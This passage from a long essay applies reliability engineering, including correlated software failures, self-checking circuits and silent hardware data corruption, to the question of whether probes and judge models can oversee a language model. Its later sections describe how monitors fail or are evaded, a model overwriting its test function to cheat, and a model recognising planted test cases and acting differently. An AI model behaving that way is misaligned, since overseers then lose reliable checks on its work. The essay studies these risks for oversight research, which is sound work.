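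This reply seems convincing on the narrow question of independence, although *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still calls fault correlation a debatable topic (Michael Lyu was another of the critics). The practical implications of the result are less obvious. Knight and Leveson never claimed that redundancy fails, and their data show that it helps. A single program failed on average on 0.0007 of the inputs, while a group of three with majority voting failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about 0.000001 of the inputs, more than 600 times less often than a single program.

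The correlation removed most of the promised benefit, but the remaining benefit was still large. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that these figures are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer who has built one system can't tell from the average whether it is more or less reliable than a single program.

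### Why separate work produces joint failures

It may seem odd that people who never spoke to each other wrote programs that failed together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is what one should expect. Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, the choice of one tells us nothing about the other, so they both fail with probability θ(x)². A system in use meets many different inputs, so the probability of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all of them:

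P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

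A few hard inputs can have a big effect. Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that one program in a thousand fails on each of the rest.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | θ | Adds to the mean of θ | Adds to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00000099 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00599 | 0.00250 |

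A single program fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0036% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.25%, about 70 times higher. When one program fails, the other also fails 42% of the time. Adding a second program as a check therefore reduces the rate of undetected failure by a factor of 2.4, compared with the factor of 167 expected if failures were independent.

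Adding more programs to a majority vote reduces failures slowly, if at all. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas 5 would be enough if they failed independently. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability.

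The formula probably underestimates how often a language model and its check on itself fail together. It assumes that the two programs fail independently on any given input, which is reasonable when different people wrote them. An answer and a signal computed by the same network don't meet that condition, so the probability of joint failure may include another positive term in addition to the variance.

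But there is also a way to get a better result than Eckhardt and Lee's. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that developers build by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Say that method A fails on 2% of cases in one half of the inputs and never in the other half, while B does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of inputs overall, so independence predicts joint failure on 0.01% of them, but in fact the two never fail together.

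According to Littlewood and colleagues, the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Showing the negative covariance took 13 programs built one way and 29 built another, more than any real project will have. The researchers see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that a very different method can be a bad choice if it fails more often.

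However, Littlewood and Miller's result shows that the weakest step in the case against self-checks is the inference from shared weights to shared errors. The overlap in errors depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both answering and checking. In CountDown, the hard inputs may differ, because a model could be poor at the search and still very reliable at the comparison. Recalling a fact and then checking it from memory is much closer to running the same program twice.

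Engineers rarely know θ for every input, so they often summarise the problem in one number. The beta factor, β, is the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from a common cause. For two components that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if their failures were independent. The common cause accounts for over 90% of the joint failures. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites β values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, so 0.1 is near the low end.

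Better components reduce joint failure less than one would hope. If p falls tenfold to 0.001 and β stays the same, joint failure also falls about tenfold, to 0.0001, not a hundredfold. Littlewood raises the possibility that β rises as p falls, because the usual methods of improving a component may remove the faults peculiar to it and leave the common ones. He found little hard evidence either way. There is now some evidence for language models, and it suggests that β does rise.

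### Three accidents

The formulas represent common causes as a number. Official investigations of three accidents illustrate what such causes look like and how reassuring a system can appear while they are present.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which track a rocket's motion, so that one could take over if the other failed. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that both ran the same software, inherited from Ariane 4. The software had to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in 16 bits, and the number was too large because Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4. The backup unit shut down, and a fraction of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, and a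 second identical unit is a sensible defence against those.

XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008 during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that water had got into two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier. The water froze during the flight, and both sensors stuck at nearly the same angle. The computers were designed to discard any reading that differed from the other two, so they discarded the correct one. When the crew slowed down to check the automatic protection against flying too slowly, it did not activate because it relied on the frozen sensors.

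On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. According to the president's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, operators judged whether the valve was shut by a control room light that showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open. When the command ended, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

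Of the three, Three Mile Island is closest to the worry about self-verification signals. The indicator light worked as designed, but it showed what the control system had ordered, and operators took it to show the valve's actual position. A probe that only reflects the model's own judgement of its answer would have the same defect. The Perpignan crash is more of a warning for anyone who plans to take a majority vote of several probes on one model.

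Three accidents can't show how often redundancy fails, because flights on which the backup worked aren't investigated. Littlewood and colleagues knew of several safety-critical systems that ran different programs side by side, and of no catastrophic failure in them that anyone had traced to a software design fault. Some of these systems also handle disagreement more cautiously than the A320 did. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs in parallel and disconnect if the outputs differ too much, and a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its programs disagree. Both systems respond without determining which program is right. A monitor on a language model could likewise treat a mismatch between answer and signal as a reason to stop and investigate, though it would miss cases where the two match and are both wrong.

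### Whether a different model would fail separately

If shared weights cause the problem, a different model could do the monitoring. Many developers already use one language model to grade another's output. Whether this avoids common-mode failure depends on how much the models' mistakes differ, which several groups have now measured.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose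 the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. But this is the same point Eckhardt and Lee made, and shared errors are just as much a problem for an overseer when the question misleads everyone as when the models resemble each other. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company.

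More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they differed in company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a more careful measure. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree a lot merely by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right on 81% of questions. So Goel and colleagues computed

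κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Observed agreement counts only when both models favour the same option, so two different wrong answers don't count, and it uses the models' probabilities for each option as well as their final choices.

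They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Littlewood worried about this pattern, in which common failures make up a larger share of the total as individual failures become rarer. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The cause is unclear, and because both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, they don't show how alike the models' mistakes are in long pieces of work.

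Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and score weakened after controlling for accuracy, but it remained for all nine judges. The effect is presumably strongest when a model judges its own work.

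Using a panel of judges doesn't get around this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At ρ = 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a nine-model panel was worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

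A majority vote is sometimes less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is a real example of the case Eckhardt and Lee described, in which voters become more reliably wrong as their number grows.

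An outside model can still be useful as a monitor. Experiments with AI-written software have given results much like Knight and Leveson's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one in which majority voting among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining different models brought less than half the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently. It also found that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public data and test on the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between builder and checker, and doing so again whenever either changes.

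The measurements also weaken the case against internal signals somewhat, because they show that outside models do not fail independently of the model they watch. Both kinds of monitor share faults with that model, and which shares fewer depends on the task. An outside model may have learned the same misconceptions, even though its weights are different. A probe relies on the model's own weights, but it uses information that is unavailable to any outside judge, and its training labels can come from a source that does not share the model's errors, such as an exact calculation.

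That extra information may even help reveal shared errors. When every judge makes the same mistake, their scores look the same as when they are all right, so averaging the scores can't expose it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives conditions under which hidden states can expose it, using a method that doesn't require known correct answers or assume that errors are independent. The method looks for contradictions. If the readings mark claims as true that can't all be true, at least one reading is wrong, whatever the other models output. This gives only a minimum for the amount of shared error, because models that consistently share a false belief produce no contradiction.

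## The conditional case: what self-checking hardware can be trusted to detect

Engineers who build computers for telephone exchanges, aircraft and nuclear plants have long known that a checker inside a machine can break along with it. They therefore trust a self-check only to catch a stated class of faults, and only if a fault in the checker also becomes visible. People who take the conditional view of self-verification signals hope that probes can be trusted under similar conditions.

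### Circuits that reveal their own faults

The theory goes back to Carter and Schneider, who in 1968 described computers that check themselves while running. *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes* (Anderson and Metze, 1973) then showed how to build checkers that also signal their own faults.

A self-checking circuit treats only some patterns of 0s and 1s as valid outputs. Engineers choose these patterns, called codewords, so that a fault tends to produce some other pattern. In an m-out-of-n code, for instance, every codeword has exactly m ones among its n bits. A 3-out-of-6 code has 20 codewords out of 64 possible patterns, and 110100 is one of them. A fault that only turns 1s into 0s, or only turns 0s into 1s, changes the number of 1s, so the result can't be a codeword. But a fault that flips one bit each way could turn 110100 into 101100, which also has three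 1s, and the code would not reveal it.

The engineer has to state which faults the circuit should handle. The usual choice is the stuck-at model, in which a failure leaves a wire permanently at 0 or 1. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 2,000 such single faults, and an engineer can go through them one by one. Smith and Metze (1975), in a report on design rules for self-checking checkers, chose this model because it is easy to work with and covers most of the common failures, though they acknowledge that it doesn't cover all of them.

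Smith and Metze also define the two properties that matter most, crediting Anderson's PhD thesis. A circuit is fault-secure if, under every fault on the list, its output for any valid input is either the correct codeword or detectably invalid. A circuit is self-testing if every fault on the list causes an invalid output for at least one valid input. A circuit with both properties is totally self-checking.

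A circuit needs to be both fault-secure and self-testing. If it is only fault-secure, a fault that never changes its output can go unnoticed, and a later fault may combine with it to produce a wrong codeword. A circuit that is only self-testing will eventually reveal its fault, but it may first produce wrong outputs that look valid. When a circuit has both properties, any wrong output is detectably invalid, and ordinary use exposes each fault.

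This still depends on the timing of faults. Omaña, Rossi and Metra state the conventional assumptions in *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker*. They are that faults occur one at a time, and that enough time passes between faults for every valid input to pass through the circuit.

A checker must also produce an invalid output for every invalid input when it has no faults. Smith and Metze call such a checker code-disjoint. Without this property, a fault-free checker could still let errors through.

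### Two wires for one verdict

A checker with a single output wire can't reveal all its own faults. If 1 means "fine" and the wire sticks at 1, the checker will always output "fine". Designers therefore give it two output wires. The outputs (0,1) and (1,0) both mean "fine", while (0,0) and (1,1) mean that something is wrong in the data or the checker.

The two-rail checker is a small example. A two-rail code carries each bit on two wires with opposite values, so (1,0) and (0,1) are valid pairs and (0,0) and (1,1) are not. The checker takes two pairs, (x0, y0) and (x1, y1), and computes

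z1 = x0y1 + y0x1
z2 = x0x1 + y0y1,

where a product means AND and a plus sign means OR. Its outputs for the four valid inputs and two of the invalid ones are as follows.

| (x0, y0) | (x1, y1) | (z1, z2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | fine |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | fine |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | fine |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | fine |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | alarm |
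| (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | alarm |

For valid inputs, z1 is 1 when the pairs differ and z2 is 1 when they match, so exactly one output is 1. Suppose z1 sticks at 1. While the pairs differ, the output is still correct, because z1 should be 1 anyway. The first time they match, the checker gives (1,1) instead of (0,1), which is an alarm. If the data vary at random, the alarm takes about two inputs on average.

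But if the pairs happen always to differ, the fault stays hidden. An invalid input that should give (0,0) now gives (1,0), which signals no error. Faults inside the checker can be harder to expose. Each of the four products in the equations equals 1 for only one of the four valid inputs, so if a product sticks at 0, the fault shows only when that input occurs.

Omaña and colleagues point out that engineers usually build larger checkers as trees of these small ones, and that each small checker generally has to receive all four valid inputs. In a working system, it may not receive them all. *Fault secure property versus strongly code disjoint checkers* describes how this problem can get worse over time. An undetectable fault in an earlier checker narrows the range of inputs that reach the final checker, which can then lose its ability to reveal its own faults.

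Omaña and colleagues designed a checker that needs only two valid input words to expose nearly all the faults they considered. But some broken transistors never affect its output on valid inputs and can stop it from detecting invalid ones. They can be found only by taking the checker out of service and feeding it deliberately invalid words. Anderson and Metze had presented avoiding such periodic tests as a benefit of self-checking design, which was true for the faults they considered, but the tests became necessary when the list of faults grew.

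### Duplicated computers

Lockstep processors apply the same idea to a whole computer. Two identical processors receive the same inputs and run the same instructions at the same time, and a comparator raises an alarm when their outputs differ. The comparator can be a two-rail checker if the designer inverts one processor's outputs, so that each output from the other processor is paired with its inverted counterpart. Telephone exchanges used duplicated processors from the 1960s, and car makers now use lockstep chips in brakes and steering.

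Duplication detects a much wider class of faults than a code does, because nobody has to list the ways a processor can fail. The fault only has to affect the two copies differently. *SiliFuzz (2021)*, which describes a Google system for finding faulty processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which every chip of a given design shares, from electrical defects, which occur in only one or a few chips. Lockstep catches electrical defects but misses logic bugs and software errors, because both processors make the same mistake.

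Airbus deals with software errors in its fly-by-wire aircraft by running different software on the two channels of each flight control computer. The command channel moves the control surfaces, and the monitor channel separately calculates what the command should be. If the channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that these systems had by then seen enormous use, with apparently no critical failure where Airbus had used different software. They also mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering out false spikes in sensor data. That algorithm had no differently designed backup. The record therefore supports the method only for the parts of the system where Airbus applied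 it, which did not include sensor processing.

### Processors that miscalculate in silence

Most computers have no second processor to check the first one's results against. Their designers assume that a processor either works or visibly stops, but in 2021 engineers at Google and Meta reported that this assumption was failing in their data centres. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores that had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes gave wrong results with no other symptom, which is usually called silent data corruption.

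*Unreliability At Scale (2021)* quotes Google's finding of a few faulty cores per several thousand machines and Meta's finding of hundreds of faulty processors. One of Meta's processors computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156, although it got the 52nd power right. The calculation gave the size of a file, so the system treated the file as empty and never wrote it to the database.

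In one of Google's cases, a faulty core encrypted data wrongly but made the matching mistake when it decrypted them. A self-check that encrypted and then decrypted data on that core therefore passed every time. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. Repeating the calculation on the faulty core would not have exposed the error either, because the core made it consistently.

Training large AI models has made the problem more visible because it keeps thousands of chips busy for months. According to *LLM-PRISM (2026)*, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. A single defective chip can produce errors rarely. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing (2025)* gives a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours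 of checking for known defective AI accelerators, or about one every 45 days.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty. The faulty machines' errors usually changed individual calculations only slightly, but they could lead the model to different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in the training loss.

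Existing hardware checks were designed for other faults. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect data in memory but not the arithmetic a chip performs on them. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and found that neither these codes nor temperature sensors caught the faults. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases. Another 40% appeared after around a year in service, so a clean test result becomes less reliable as a chip ages.

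Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Many faults depended on the exact data, so a chip could pass a heavy general workload and fail on a particular batch of training text. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others in as few as 0.000001% of replays. Their solution, which has resolved 40 incidents, is to run the same training step with the same data on suspect and healthy machines and compare the results bit by bit.

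Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, check calculations during training. They put the detection rate of the chip maker NVIDIA's own diagnostic tests at about 70%, much higher than the rate for synthetic tests in the other ByteDance study. The two groups may have used different tests on different faults. Both conclude that testing chips in advance isn't enough.

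One of the checks that Lei and colleagues build on is a checksum for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates training. If 1 stands for a column of ones, then

(AB)1 = A(B1).

You can check a matrix product AB by computing its row sums in two ways. The first is to add up each row of AB. The second is to add up each row of B and then multiply A by those sums, which takes far less work than computing AB again. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip writes 26 in place of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 45, which doesn't match the 41 computed the second way.

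Modern training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding alone can make the two sides of a checksum comparison differ, and a naive checksum raises many false alarms. Lei and colleagues reduce these by keeping the checksum at higher precision and treat a mismatch only as grounds for suspicion. A slower process repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and only a confirmed error interrupts training. They also compare calculations that training performs twice anyway. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. After it was deployed, other methods found only one more corruption.

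No single check covered all the faults, and comparable systems also miss some errors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeat selected operations of cloud applications on separate cores. Their system detected 87% of injected errors with one checking core and 96% with four. Bacon reports that Google's Spanner database catches silent corruption several times a week, and that some errors still get through.

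All these figures are for accidental faults. A checksum gives much less assurance against someone trying to evade it. In the example above, changing 19 and 22 to 20 and 21 leaves the row total at 41. Random faults rarely produce two errors that cancel exactly, but a person who knows the checksum can produce them every time. An attacker can also defeat the two-rail code by flipping both wires of a pair, which produces another valid pair. Computer security therefore relies on codes that an attacker can't recompute without a secret key. A detection rate measured on random faults doesn't apply to a process that searches for undetected errors. Training against a probe may be such a process, although researchers dispute how often it leads to errors the probe misses.

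### A complex channel and a simple one

Even for accidental faults, correlated failures make it hard to estimate the reliability of a system with two channels. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of design. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody would claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it may be simple enough to have no design faults.

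Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which its design would make it fail. The argument goes like this:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
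3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion, so the two probabilities multiply.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

The fourth step doesn't hold for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same hard inputs. But B's imperfection doesn't vary from one input to the next, so hard inputs can't produce this correlation. The third step already assumes the worst about how an imperfect B behaves.

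The argument assumes that pA and pB are known, but people have to estimate them, and a misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, making the total approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which raises the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until pA and pB are 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

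The bound is also fragile because a single failure disproves a claim of perfection. If B fails once in its final testing, pB becomes 1, and the bound is no better than pA alone. Littlewood and Rushby say B then needs replacing entirely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but that is still one that almost never fails.

A second channel also brings false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that watches a working system and can declare it faulty. Each kind of error contributes its rate multiplied by its cost, so the total risk per unit of time is at most

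c₁(M₁ + F_A·P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B·P_B2).

The first bracket is the rate of missed failures, where F_A is the failure rate of the working system and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor's design allows it to miss a failure. The second bracket is the rate of false alarms, where P_B2 is the probability that the design allows them and F_B is their rate if it does. M₁ and M₂ cover shared parts such as sensors, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm.

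A modest P_B1, such as 10⁻³, helps a great deal with misses because it multiplies a failure rate that is already small. False alarms come from the monitor alone, so P_B2 has no small rate to multiply unless testing shows that F_B is low. If false alarms have serious consequences, P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶.

In 1997, while the crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 was trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor falsely detected a failed data connection. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The system reset itself, and the pilots' instrument displays temporarily went blank. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault they wanted to detect.

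In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. One of the main computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still rated it the healthier of the two, so the warning never reached the crew.

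### What carries over to a probe

An overseer who wants to trust a probe the way engineers trust a self-checking circuit would start with a list of possible faults. Engineers can derive that list for a circuit from its wiring diagram. There is no agreed list of the ways a language model can go wrong, and categories like "wrong answer" or "reward hacking" are too broad to test case by case.

An overseer could define narrower fault classes, such as arithmetic slips in CountDown or answers copied from a hint, and claim only the measured rate at which a probe catches each. Separate rates matter because Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed some kinds of reasoning failure far more often than others. This claim would still be weaker than fault-security, which guarantees that a circuit never gives a wrong codeword under the listed faults. A probe only makes undetected errors less frequent, and someone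 has to keep measuring how often they occur.

The overseer would also need to notice when the probe itself stops working. Like a hardware checker with one output wire, a probe with one output can get stuck at "fine", and the overseer can't tell that reading from a correct one. When the model makes frequent mistakes, ordinary use tests the probe to some extent. For example, if a model usually gets a quarter of its answers wrong and the probe hasn't flagged an error all day, the probe has probably failed.

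Rare faults don't test a monitor this way. Suppose again that a monitor catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, and that 1 output in 1,000 is a hack. It raises about 109 alarms in 10,000 outputs. If it started flagging hacks no more often than honest outputs, it would raise about 100. Chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way, so an overseer who only counted alarms would not notice the change.

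An overseer can test the alarm by regularly inserting cases with a known fault, much as Omaña and colleagues feed invalid words to their checker. If the probe catches 300 planted errors in a row, its miss rate is unlikely to be above 1%, since a probe that missed 1% of errors would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 catches in a row.

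This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Littlewood and Rushby require something similar of software testing, where test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in actual use. The synthetic tests that missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs didn't meet that requirement, and planted errors in language models may not either. Gemma was much better at recognising wrong answers that GPT-4o had made up than at recognising its own, so a test with made-up answers would make its self-check look better than it is.

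ByteDance's engineers got around this by replaying the workload that had caused the failure. An overseer could likewise keep a library of real failures and rerun them after every update. But the updated model may no longer make those mistakes. The overseer could then give it the old wrong answer as text and read its hidden states, but the new model didn't write that answer, so the answer is again a planted error. The library would also contain only failures that somebody had already found.

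A linear probe is one weighted sum, so an engineer could prove that the software computes it correctly, but that proof wouldn't make the probe possibly perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. It would still be uncertain whether a high sum means that the answer is right, and this varies from one answer to the next. In discussing the 1997 incident, they likewise point out that a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it monitors. Every probe described so far is known to miss errors, so its pB is 1, and the bound reduces to the model's own error rate.

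An overseer can estimate the rate of undetected errors by multiplying the model's error rate by the probe's miss rate on those errors. For Gemma's trivia answers, this is 24.5% × 68%, or about 17%, so an alarm based on its verdict would have cut undetected errors by only about a third. Leaving common causes aside, a simple channel with pB = 10⁻² guarantees at least a hundredfold reduction.

Some monitors for language models could plausibly be perfect, but these are exact checks rather than probes. For example, a few lines of code can recompute a CountDown solution and compare it with the target. Wong and colleagues' model cheated by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and a program that checked whether that function had changed could have caught that particular cheat every time. The two-channel argument works best where an exact check exists, which is also where an overseer least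 needs a probe. Probes are more useful for questions with no exact check, but there an overseer has to rely on their measured error rates.

Separate construction partly carries over to probes. One team can train the model and another the probe, using labels from an outside source and keeping the probe's outputs out of the model's training. Airbus does roughly this with its two channels. An aircraft monitor may also share sensors with the system it checks, but designers can add another sensor to reduce the overlap. A probe's only input is the model's hidden states, so the term for shared parts in the risk formula may be the largest one.

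A self-checking circuit responds to a planted invalid word exactly as it would to the same word in service, but a language model might not, and this difference is the hardest to deal with. Volkswagen's engine software, for example, detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A language model might also detect signs that a case is planted, such as an oddly convenient loophole, and its hidden states might then differ from those on a real case, even if nobody intended this. An overseer can make planted cases harder to recognise by building them from real traffic. Passing the tests still wouldn't show that a probe works in ordinary use, because a probe that works only on cases the model recognises as tests would pass them too.

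## Does the signal track the truth or the model's own opinion?

An overseer who relies on a probe's measured error rate also needs to know which errors the probe misses. If the probe reflects the model's opinion of its answer, meaning the verdict the model would give if asked, it won't flag the error when the model is confidently wrong. Asking the model won't reveal these sincere errors either. To catch them, a probe has to track the truth more closely than the model's own verdict does.

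Ordinary test scores can't separate the two possibilities, because a model's opinion of its answers is often right. Imagine a probe that outputs nothing except the model's yes-or-no verdict. Its AUROC for correctness is

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2,

where a is the share of right answers that the model endorses and b is the share of wrong answers that it endorses. Gemma's rates on trivia, 98% and 68%, give 0.65. If it had endorsed only 20% of its wrong answers, the result would be 0.89. Either way, the probe would miss every wrong answer that the model endorsed.

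### How models judge their own mistakes

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's mistakes were to accept. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

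Without such an adjustment, the comparison can mislead. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been hard to spot. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) kept the candidate answers, prompt and decision rule fixed and changed only the checker. A model judged its own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did.

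A check can also fail because it stops too early. A claim usually has several parts, and a careful checker accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that models often check only the most prominent part and accept the claim if that part holds. They call this salient-constraint checking. Standard tests don't reveal it because the false claims in those tests usually get the prominent part wrong.

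The researchers therefore wrote about 200 false claims for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables, and charts. The prominent part of each claim was true, and the error lay elsewhere, for instance in how several facts combined. All eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of the ordinary false claims about charts and 61% of the new ones. For clinical trials, GPT-5.4 rejected 94% and 89%. Telling Gemini to check every part of a claim made it reject more true claims as well as more false ones, so it didn't get better at distinguishing them.

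The researchers supplied these claims, but the same shortcut would let a model endorse its own wrong answer whenever that answer meets the most obvious requirement. A probe that follows the model's verdict would then also label the answer correct, and better calibration would not help.

### Separating "correct" from "judged correct"

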